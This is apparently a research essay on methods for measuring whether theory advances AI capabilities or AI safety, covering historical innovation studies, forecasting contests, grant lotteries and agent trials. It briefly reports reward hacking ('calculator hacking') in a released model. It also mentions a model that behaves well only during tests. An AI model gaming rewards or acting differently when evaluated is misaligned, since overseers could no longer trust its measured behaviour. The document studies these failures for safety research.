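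TRACES followed some of these histories back to the 1850s. Its account of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends in the early 1950s, when ferrites first went into commercial computers. About 70% of the events in the five histories were "non-mission" research, which scientists did without special regard for its use. These events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

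| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Events | 710 | About 340 |
| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for some science | 1850s |
| Latest events | After engineering development had begun | First practical version |
| Share from undirected or non-mission research | Less than 0.5% | About 70% |

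### How the methods produced opposite answers

Critics of Project Hindsight objected mainly that its teams did not look back far enough. The teams usually traced research back to 1945, and for some science to 1935, which were nine and 19 years before development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, some results of undirected research took 20 years or more to reach development, compared with about nine for basic research on an assigned problem. The teams were therefore bound to miss much of the undirected research.

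The look-back period cannot explain the whole difference, however. Suppose TRACES had counted only events from the 20 years before each innovation. Of every 100 events it found, about 70 were non-mission research, 20 were application-oriented research and 10 were development. Leaving out earlier events would remove 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the application-oriented ones, so 21 non-mission events, about 12 application-oriented ones and at most 10 in development would remain. Non-mission research would still account for at least 48% of the events, roughly a hundred times its share in Project Hindsight.

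Much of the remaining difference probably comes from definitions. Project Hindsight counted research as directed if it addressed an identifiable general problem. TRACES counted it as mission-oriented only if it supplied information for a specific application. Suppose a physicist studies how crystals conduct electricity because engineers need smaller amplifiers, but has no particular device in mind. Hindsight would have counted this research as directed, while TRACES could have counted it as non-mission. Each TRACES team also classified its own events without detailed common rules.

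The choice of cases also affected the results. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, which left out any knowledge that both designs relied on, such as Newton's laws. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with LSTMs leaves out backpropagation for the same reason. The Hindsight teams also counted ideas that came after engineering development had started, when people are mostly solving engineering problems. These ideas made up about 41% of the events for the Lance missile and 60% for the second Minuteman. TRACES, by contrast, stopped at the first practical version of something new.

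Both studies could therefore be roughly right, since undirected science may matter a great deal when a technology is new and much less when engineers are improving it. If so, theory might contribute more to a kind of safety method that does not yet exist, such as a reliable test for deception, than to the next improvement of the Transformer. But five innovations, chosen by an institute working for an agency that funds non-mission research, are weak evidence for such a general rule.

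Neither study measured how much each event mattered. Project Hindsight gave the transistor no more weight than a new way of welding. The Defense Department defended equal weights by arguing that a missile's computer needs every part, so a transistor would be of little use if the other components were still large and heavy. A finished missile does need every part, but losing one idea might have delayed it longer than losing another. Engineers might soon have found another way to weld aluminium, whereas replacing the transistor could have taken decades.

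The Department also warned against using its figures to dismiss fundamental research, and doubted that someone who didn't know quantum theory could have invented the transistor. Less than 16% of the technology events drew on science from after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. The Department did not report these groups separately, although the first would suggest that theory contributes to technology and the other two that it does not.

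### Following citations from patents

Computers later let researchers trace millions of inventions instead of a few dozen. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. They measured the distance from a patent to a paper in citations, so a paper that the patent cites directly is one step away, and a paper cited only by that paper is two steps away.

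Of the papers that had been cited at least once, 80% were linked to a later patent by a chain of citations, and 61% of patents were linked back to a paper. The chains were typically two to four citations long. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents and mathematics among the furthest. A greater distance usually means a longer delay. If each citation reached back five years, a theorem four citations away from a patent would be twenty years older than the patent.

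These shares support TRACES less than they seem to, because a chain of citations is a weak connection between a paper and a patent. Suppose a patent cites five papers and every paper cites 30 others. Ignoring overlaps, the patent has 150 papers two steps away, 4,500 three steps away and 135,000 four steps away. Most of them probably had no effect on the invention. So a high share of papers can be linked to patents even if most of them contributed little.

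The distance for mathematics is also hard to interpret. American law does not allow a patent on an abstract theorem, so mathematicians' work appears in patents only when someone builds an invention on it. A large distance could mean that a theorem had little influence, or that it influenced many inventions through other people's papers.

### Using accidents of funding

To measure the effects of research, economists look for cases in which who got funding depended on luck. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found one at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

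The NIH sends each grant application to a committee of specialists, who score it, and then ranks it against others the same committee has considered. The NIH's institutes, many of which deal with particular diseases, fund applications largely in order of rank until their money runs out. Whether an application with a given score gets funded can therefore depend on how strong the committee's other applications were. This gives some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise.

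Azoulay and colleagues compared such areas and traced the links from grants to papers and from papers to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 additional patents. More than half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so counting only those in the intended field would have missed most of them.

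This is much better evidence of cause than a count of events, but it concerns the effect of funding on many kinds of medical research, not the effect of theory. Patents are also closer to a measure of capabilities than of safety. An economist could use the same design to estimate how much theory speeds up improvements in AI systems, but would need a different measure to find out whether theory makes them more trustworthy.

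The measured effect of a grant also depends on what unsuccessful applicants do without it. In 2011 Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants who narrowly won an NIH grant with applicants who narrowly lost. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, added only about one publication over five years, an increase of 7%, probably because many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere and did similar work. This kind of comparison can therefore show that one grant made little difference even if the research as a whole was essential.

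Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, studied machine learning itself, but without chance differences in funding to compare. They collected about 318,000 papers from AI conferences and compared 2007–2011 with 2013–2017, the periods before and after a neural network's success in a 2012 image-recognition contest. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the growth of a comparison group from the growth of the group of interest. If papers on neural networks rose from 100 to 300 while other papers rose from 100 to 150, the estimated effect would be 150 papers.

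By this measure, deep learning increased publications by 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing, but only by about 6% at the machine learning conferences. Its overall effect was 3.1 times that of interpretability research, but this ratio is not a reliable comparison of capabilities with safety.

The estimate does not support that reading. Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the breakthrough. Ochiai and Matsuo tested this assumption on the years before 2012, and most fields failed. The groups also affect each other, since a researcher who switches to neural networks adds a paper to one group and takes one from the other. And the outcome measured is what researchers wrote about, which can change a lot without a matching change in how capable or safe AI systems are.

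### What the counts leave out

How far back a study traces a technology can determine its result. A history of the Transformer that began ten years before its publication in 2017 would include the experiments that added attention to translation networks, but leave out Hochreiter's 1991 analysis of why training signals vanish, which led to the LSTM. A thirty-year history would include that analysis and make theory look more important. A longer period is not necessarily fairer, because almost every technology can be traced back to Newton.

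Both government studies also started from technologies that worked. This is the same selection bias that affects studies of lags, such as Redwine and Riddle's, and it makes success rates impossible to calculate. Suppose 70% of the events behind successful inventions came from non-mission research, but 90% of all research was non-mission. Each piece of non-mission research would have been less likely to contribute than other research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that its teams had not studied unused ideas and had no control group. It gave the Navaho missile as an example of why failures matter, since the missile never entered service but research for it produced a great deal of technology that other weapons used.

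Citation counts can overstate or understate what basic research contributed. Patents cite earlier work mainly to establish what is legally new about the invention, not to record where the inventor got the idea. Some citations in research papers are ceremonial, such as those to a famous theorem that played no part in the work. The most successful theories can also go uncited, as when engineers use Maxwell's equations without citing Maxwell.

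Much knowledge passes from person to person without being cited. In Project Hindsight, ideas from science events reached their users through personal contact in 45% of cases and through published reports in 53%. For design work, the share for personal contact was 79%. More than 90% of the contributors with known backgrounds had degrees in science or engineering, and the textbooks they relied on were often at least 15 years old. The Department concluded that education was a major benefit of undirected research, but it did not credit the research for this benefit when it counted events. A mathematician who joins an AI company could likewise improve its models without publishing a theorem.

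Records are also better for some contributors than for others. The team that studied the second Minuteman found that companies gladly supplied reports of their own contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the relevant staff and had less reason to search their files. This makes companies look more productive. Repeating the study might not reveal this bias. Two teams separately studied the same torpedo and found similar proportions of each type of event, but both relied on what people had recorded or remembered.

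Secrecy hides some of the evidence. Two of the 20 systems in Project Hindsight were nuclear warheads, and security rules kept the teams from studying them as thoroughly as the rest. AI has the same problem because companies have a commercial reason to hide the methods that work best. For example, if the developers of the largest models use muP without saying so, a count based on publications would understate what theory has added to capabilities.

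## Experiments that could answer the question for machine learning

Project Hindsight and TRACES studied finished technologies, so their results depended on how far back they looked and what they counted as basic research. Researchers studying machine learning can make these choices before they see any results. In some designs they can also randomly assign who gets the theory, which rules out most other explanations for a difference between the groups.

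| Design | Treatment | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance accounting | Theory came before the technique | Techniques that came before their theory | Share of the total gain |
| Registered predictions | Forecasts derived from theory | Forecasts extrapolated from trends | Error on unseen training runs and safety failures |
| Natural experiments | Theory funding that starts or stops for unrelated reasons | Similar topics with steady funding | Later capability and safety results |
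| Grant lotteries | A theory grant won by lot | Equally good proposals that lost the draw | Later capability and safety results |
| Trials with AI agents | Access to a body of theory | Identical agents without it | Scores on matched capability and safety tasks |

Several teams have run forecasting tests and agent trials close to the ones needed. The other three designs are proposals, as is a test that compares theory with an alternative on both capabilities and safety.

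### Adding up gains by origin

In provenance accounting, judges read a dated history of each innovation and classify it as theory-first or practice-first. They are not told how much each innovation helped, so they cannot favour theory by crediting it with the biggest gains. An analyst then adds the logarithms of the gains in each class, because efficiency gains multiply. An innovation that improves efficiency by a factor of g accounts for a share ln g / ln G of a total gain of G.

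Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 for language models up to 2023, which has a natural logarithm of 8.12. If the judges find only one theory-first innovation, with a gain of 1.3, its logarithm is 0.26 and theory gets 3% of the total. Chinchilla's rule for dividing computation between model size and text has a gain of 3.7 and a logarithm of 1.31. If judges count it as theory because it is a quantitative law, theory's share rises by 16 percentage points.

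| Innovations counted as theory-first | Theory's share of the log total |
|---|---|
| One with a gain of 1.3 | 3% |
| The same, plus Chinchilla's rule | 19% |
| The same, plus Chinchilla's rule and the Transformer | 92% |

Few judges would credit theory with the whole Transformer, but one might credit it with a tenth, because Hochreiter's analysis led to the LSTM, which influenced the Transformer. That tenth would add seven points, more than twice what the 1.3-fold gain contributes. The answer therefore depends largely on the definition. Judges would do better to record facts about each innovation, such as whether someone had derived it, whether someone had fitted it to data, and whether its inventors used the derivation, so that readers could apply their own definition.

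An improvement's share of the total gain also depends on scale. In the small models that Gundlach and colleagues tested, all the improvements together gained a factor of 7.9, so a 1.3-fold gain would be 13% of the log total instead of 3%. The separately measured gains multiply to 21.7 rather than 7.9, so shares based on them would add up to 149%. A fairer method is to add the innovations in every possible order and average what each one contributes. This takes 16 models for four innovations and 1,024 for ten.

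The main weakness of this design is that a theory can precede a technique without being necessary for it. Theorists derived muP before anyone used it, but another team later found good learning rates by fitting a curve. Conversely, someone who found a technique by trial and error may have relied on a mathematical education. Hiding the gains from the judges works only for obscure innovations, since any competent judge already knows that the Transformer mattered.

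A large theory-first share would support the fear that theory speeds up capabilities. A small share would fit equally well with the view that theory comes too late to matter and with Murfet's view that capabilities need hardly any theory but safety needs a lot. To tell these two views apart, someone would also have to measure the theory-first share of safety progress, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that progress.

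### A unit for safety progress

The compute-equivalent gain can measure any kind of innovation in capabilities. Safety has no such unit, partly because its components do not all change in the same way. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares 255 language models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. Risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial risks did not. A single measure of safety would have to weigh these kinds of risk against each other, and people would disagree about the weights.

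One candidate is the share of possible improvement that a method achieves, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, call the headroom closed. It is

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score),

so a model that goes from 60% to 80% on an honesty test has closed half its headroom. The team combined several tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any of them. That stops an agent from neglecting a difficult test. But going from 50% to 95% closes 90% of the headroom, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. The smaller step prevents far fewer failures per hundred uses, yet it may be much harder to achieve, and it may be the one that matters for a system that must almost never fail. A model that behaves well only during tests can also close all of its headroom.

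The computation saved in estimating a failure rate would be more like the compute-equivalent gain. In the Alignment Research Center's example of a catastrophe with three independent conditions, the saving is a factor of roughly 300 billion. Wu and colleagues conjecture that analyzing a network's structure can match any method of estimation if the analyst has a record of how training selected the weights. If they are right, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without playing any games, and this measure would apply very widely. At present it applies only to failures that someone can define exactly, mostly in random or tiny networks. Toy problems with enormous gains would also dominate any average.

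Forecast error is easier to measure on real models. If a developer predicts 10 failures per million conversations and users see 30, the forecast is off by a factor of three. Forecast error measures how well people can predict a system, but a predictable failure rate can still be far too high. It also leaves out failures nobody thought to forecast.

Years would be the most useful unit for measuring the speedup, because they apply equally to capabilities and safety. One could compare how much sooner theory brings a reliable test for deception with how much sooner it brings a given level of coding skill. This requires agreeing on what counts as a reliable test and estimating when such a test would have arrived without the theory.

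Since every candidate has a serious flaw, a study should name several in advance and report the results for all of them. A finding that theory favours safety would be convincing if it held for most of them, but weak if it depended on one.

### Predictions registered in advance

In one experiment, two teams register forecasts before a training run so that neither can adjust them to fit the result. One team derives its forecasts from theory, and the other extrapolates from smaller runs. Both get the same data and the same amount of computation. The main threat is that each team would pick cases that suit its method, so a third party chooses the runs. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to make quantitative predictions that experiments could refute, so supporters of that programme have reason to take part.

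They would find it hard to forecast the loss better than others already do. Delphi is a series of open language models of increasing size. According to Marin's description of one of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a registered forecast predicted the final loss of the largest model to within 0.2%, using a 300th of the computation needed to train it. The forecast was an extrapolation, but it relied partly on theory, because Delphi's developers set learning rates with a rule related to muP. Badly chosen learning rates at some sizes could have distorted the trend. Repeating the forecast with learning rates chosen without that rule would show how much the theory contributed.

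A model's abilities are harder to forecast than its loss. The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the problems in a test of school mathematics. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a standard extrapolation from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations gave a figure 13 percentage points too low. Small models solve almost none of the problems, so their scores show no trend. The Stanford team therefore gave the models hints, which made the problems easier by varying amounts, and extrapolated from the resulting scores. The new forecast was within three percentage points. The improvement came from a clever experiment rather than a theory of learning, and it raises the accuracy that a theory has to beat.

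The law of Cagnetta and colleagues is a good candidate for a registered test. They could measure their two exponents on a new collection of text and publish a forecast before other researchers trained models on it. The computation for the model that supplies γ would have to count towards their budget. Their theory also makes predictions that one could not get by extrapolating a trend line. If n is the number of preceding tokens a model may use, the learning curves for different values of n should merge into one when we divide the amount of text by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ). Cagnetta and colleagues also expect the law to fail for shallow networks, which would be slow to learn patterns even within the stretch of text they can use. Correctly forecasting this failure would be strong evidence for the theory, because extrapolation gives no reason to expect it.

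OpenAI has tested registered forecasts of safety failures, although its forecasting method did not use a theory of learning. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as their forecast for the released model. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated their method after the model's release.

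The forecasts beat those based on deliberately difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but not the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in the training rewards that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

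Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in the tools available to the model. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A contest between theory and trends should therefore use the same environment for the forecasts and the outcomes, or engineering problems could hide any difference between the methods.

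Researchers can also make forecasts before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data would make a given failure more common. Leading language models did little better than chance when asked directly. In the best method, an AI system rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how prone the original model was to it. Given one case where the failure became more common and one where it did not, this method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time.

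A useful benchmark for theorists tests forecasts of whether the failure will become more common. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The failure became more common in about 22% of the test cases, and always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. The best method scored 0.134. None of the methods tested came from a theory of learning. Data attribution, which estimates how training examples affect behaviour, would be an obvious method to try. The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

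Rare, severe failures are harder still to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested a method that forecasts the worst failure in deployment from a much smaller set of tests. On harmful prompts, its forecasts were too low for all 11 language models. The researchers then trained models whose worst failures were easier to forecast. Such training might make models safer to use, but it also means forecasts can improve without better theory. Competing forecasters must therefore work on the same models.

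Among contests, the Alignment Research Center's comes closest to testing theory against its alternative. Entrants could analyse a random network's weights, sample its outputs or do both. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* sets out the rules of the final phase, which let every entrant use about 2.2 trillion operations per network, enough to run it about 65,000 times. The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but random networks have no learned misbehaviour to forecast.

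If theory-based forecasts clearly beat trend extrapolation at predicting safety failures, but not at predicting losses and test scores, advocates of foundations would have their best evidence so far. The opposite result would support people who think theory mainly helps capabilities. If extrapolation were more accurate on both, sceptics could fairly say that engineers do not need to wait for a theory.

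### Funding that changes by accident or by lot

A forecasting contest tests theories that already exist. To learn what more money for theory would achieve, researchers need cases where funding changed for reasons unrelated to a topic's promise. Suppose a government stops funding some areas of learning theory because of a budget dispute. Researchers could compare later results in those areas with results in similar areas whose funding continued. If safety results fell by 30% relative to the comparison areas and capability results fell by 10%, that would mean theory had contributed more to safety than to capabilities.

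The main threat to this design is that funding seldom changes for reasons unrelated to progress in AI. The Safeguarded AI programme moved money to mathematical tools because AI was improving faster than expected, and that improvement would affect later capability and safety results even if the funding had stayed the same. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem in medicine by using chance differences in the strength of competing applications. Their approach would work for learning theory if funders released the scores of rejected proposals. Ochiai and Matsuo studied a scientific breakthrough rather than a change in funding, and the success of neural networks was itself a reason for researchers to change topic.

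A funding lottery makes the change random by design. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a funder sets a minimum standard and draws at random from the proposals that meet it. Funders including the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have already used it. One objection is that a weak proposal can win while a clearly better one loses.

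Funders can reduce that risk by accepting the best proposals outright and holding a lottery only for those near the cut-off. But a proposal's chance of winning then depends on small differences in scores. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), two proposals each have a one-half chance of getting the last award. If a third proposal scores slightly higher, it joins the draw and each proposal's chance becomes one third. Anyone who evaluates the lottery therefore needs a record of every proposal's chance, so that they can give more weight to a winner that had a one-third chance than to one that had a one-half chance.

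To test the effect of theory, a funder would choose among borderline theory proposals by lottery and follow both winners and losers for ten years or more. Detecting a modest effect might take about 390 winners and 390 losers. A funder with 40 borderline theory proposals a year would need almost 20 years to collect that many, so several funders would have to pool their results. If the lottery also included proposals for experiments, funders could learn whether theory is a better use of the money, as well as whether extra money helps.

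The main threat is that people who lost the draw would benefit too, because anyone can use a published theorem. If the theorem helped both groups equally, the lottery would show no effect. Losers may also find money elsewhere, as many did in Jacob and Lefgren's study of medical grants. A funder could reduce the spread of benefits by drawing lots among whole topics, but there are far fewer topics than proposals.

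If the lottery winners' work led to more safety results than the losers' work and to few extra capability results, the case for funding theory would be strong. If capability results increased as much as safety results or more, that would support opponents of theory funding. If the two groups produced similar numbers of both, that would fit the view that theory takes too long to matter, but benefits that reached both groups could also produce this result.

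### A trial with AI research agents

Ochiai and Matsuo dismissed a randomized trial of research topics because nobody can force researchers to write about a particular one. AI agents make such a trial practical because an experimenter can start hundreds of identical copies and assign each a topic. Half the copies would receive a body of theory, such as the main papers on singular learning theory. Within each half, some would work on a capability task, such as lowering a small model's loss with a fixed amount of computation, and the rest on a safety task, such as making a model less deceptive without making it less capable.

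In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent. They gave six agents six capability tasks, including classifying photographs of birds and forecasting time series. Each agent attempted each task twice, once with papers and code from earlier human work and once without, and had up to 24 hours on one chip. The references improved the result in 20 of the 36 comparisons, worsened it in 15 and made no difference in one. If references had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

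The agents opened only 5.4% of the references they received, so the trial is weak evidence of how much the references could help an agent that studied them. If only half the agents in a trial use the theory, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs four times as many runs to detect it. Experimenters should put the theory in the agents' instructions and check that they can apply it before the trial starts. Even agents that read more may not work very differently. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that agents able to look up more papers moved further from their starting ideas, but that this access did not fundamentally change how they explored.

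An even greater threat is that the agents denied a theory have already learned it in training. Withholding the papers on muP, for example, does not remove what a model learned about it from the internet. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) deals with a similar problem by using research that was not yet public. Experts gave agents the research questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the finished papers as they would for a leading conference. A trial of theory would need the theory itself to be unpublished. AI systems now prove new theorems fast enough to supply some, but the trial would then measure the value of very new theory, which may be less useful than mature theory.

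The agents without theory should also get something to read, such as equally long reports of experiments. Otherwise the trial might only show that longer instructions help or distract an agent. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's comparison on safety tasks, 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But both had read the same survey of the literature, so the trial tested whether a human or the agents should choose the direction and couldn't show whether human knowledge helps.

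The choice of theory could also determine the result. muP would help with tasks about training speed, and differential privacy with tasks about protecting data. One panel should therefore choose the theories and another the tasks, without either seeing the other's list. The capabilities and safety tasks should be about equally difficult, meaning that agents without the theories make similar progress on both.

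Advocates of foundations would expect the theory to improve safety results more than capability results. People who worry about capabilities would expect it to improve capability results at least as much. If agents that had been shown to understand the theory gained almost nothing on either kind of task, sceptics would have good evidence that the theory has little immediate use, but not that it will never be useful.

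### How many runs the trial needs

Results vary from run to run even when nothing else changes. A standard deviation measures that variation, and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups is conventionally small. Suppose the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, and accept a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. The number of runs in each group is

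n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. With 30 runs in each group, as in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's comparison, a trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.72 standard deviations or more.

Showing that theory helps safety more than capabilities is harder, because it means comparing two differences. If theory raises safety results by 0.3 standard deviations and capability results by 0.1, the experimenters have to detect a difference of 0.2. Estimating that difference involves four uncertain averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and each of the four groups needs about 785 runs, for a total of about 3,140.

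The experiment is affordable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of one agent at about $4 an hour, so 3,140 runs of 48 hours would cost about $600,000, plus the chips for training models. Expert grading could cost more, adding about $1.9 million if each result took four hours at $150 an hour, the rate that team paid its human researchers.

More runs can't make up for too few tasks. Suppose the effect of theory varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, on the same scale. Even with unlimited runs, the experimenters would need about 36 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between capability and safety tasks in general. Yang and colleagues had six capability tasks, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten safety failures.

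Measuring gains in standard deviations also does not make capabilities and safety comparable. If theory raises scores by two points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations on tasks where the standard deviation between runs is ten points, and 0.4 where it is five. Theory could therefore appear to favour safety only because scores on the safety tasks varied less. Equal gains in standard deviations also need not benefit the world equally. The experimenters should therefore also report the results as headroom closed and as computation saved, where the tasks allow it.

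### Why a short trial misses a long lag

A trial that gives agents two days can measure only what they can do with a theory in that time. A trial of linear logic in 1987 would have shown no effect on program safety, and a funder who relied on that result might have dropped an idea that later helped make Android safer.

The lag could also bias the comparison between capabilities and safety. If theory helps capabilities sooner than safety, as the learning-rate rules did, the results of a short trial might suggest that it mainly helps capabilities, even if safety would gain more over twenty years.

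Experimenters could learn something about the lag by giving agents the same idea at different stages of its development. For memory safety, one group might get the papers on linear logic, another the papers on ownership types, and a third the Rust compiler. If only the compiler helped, most of the lag would lie in turning theory into a tool, and funders could concentrate on that step. Agents already know Rust, which would make this test difficult, but the same approach would work with newer ideas.

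Longer trials would let agents build the tools themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had 12 agents work together for a week on a larger model. But agents that share their findings are not independent, so a team of 12 counts as one run. At $4 an hour per agent, 3,140 such teams would cost about $25 million. A week is also far shorter than the roughly five years between the first analyses that led to muP, in 2018, and its first outside user, in 2023.

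Even a much longer agent trial would not measure how long companies take to adopt a finished method, which averaged about 7.5 years in Redwine and Riddle's cases. Researchers can use a grant lottery to follow an idea through to adoption, but the results would come too late for anyone choosing what to fund in the next three years.
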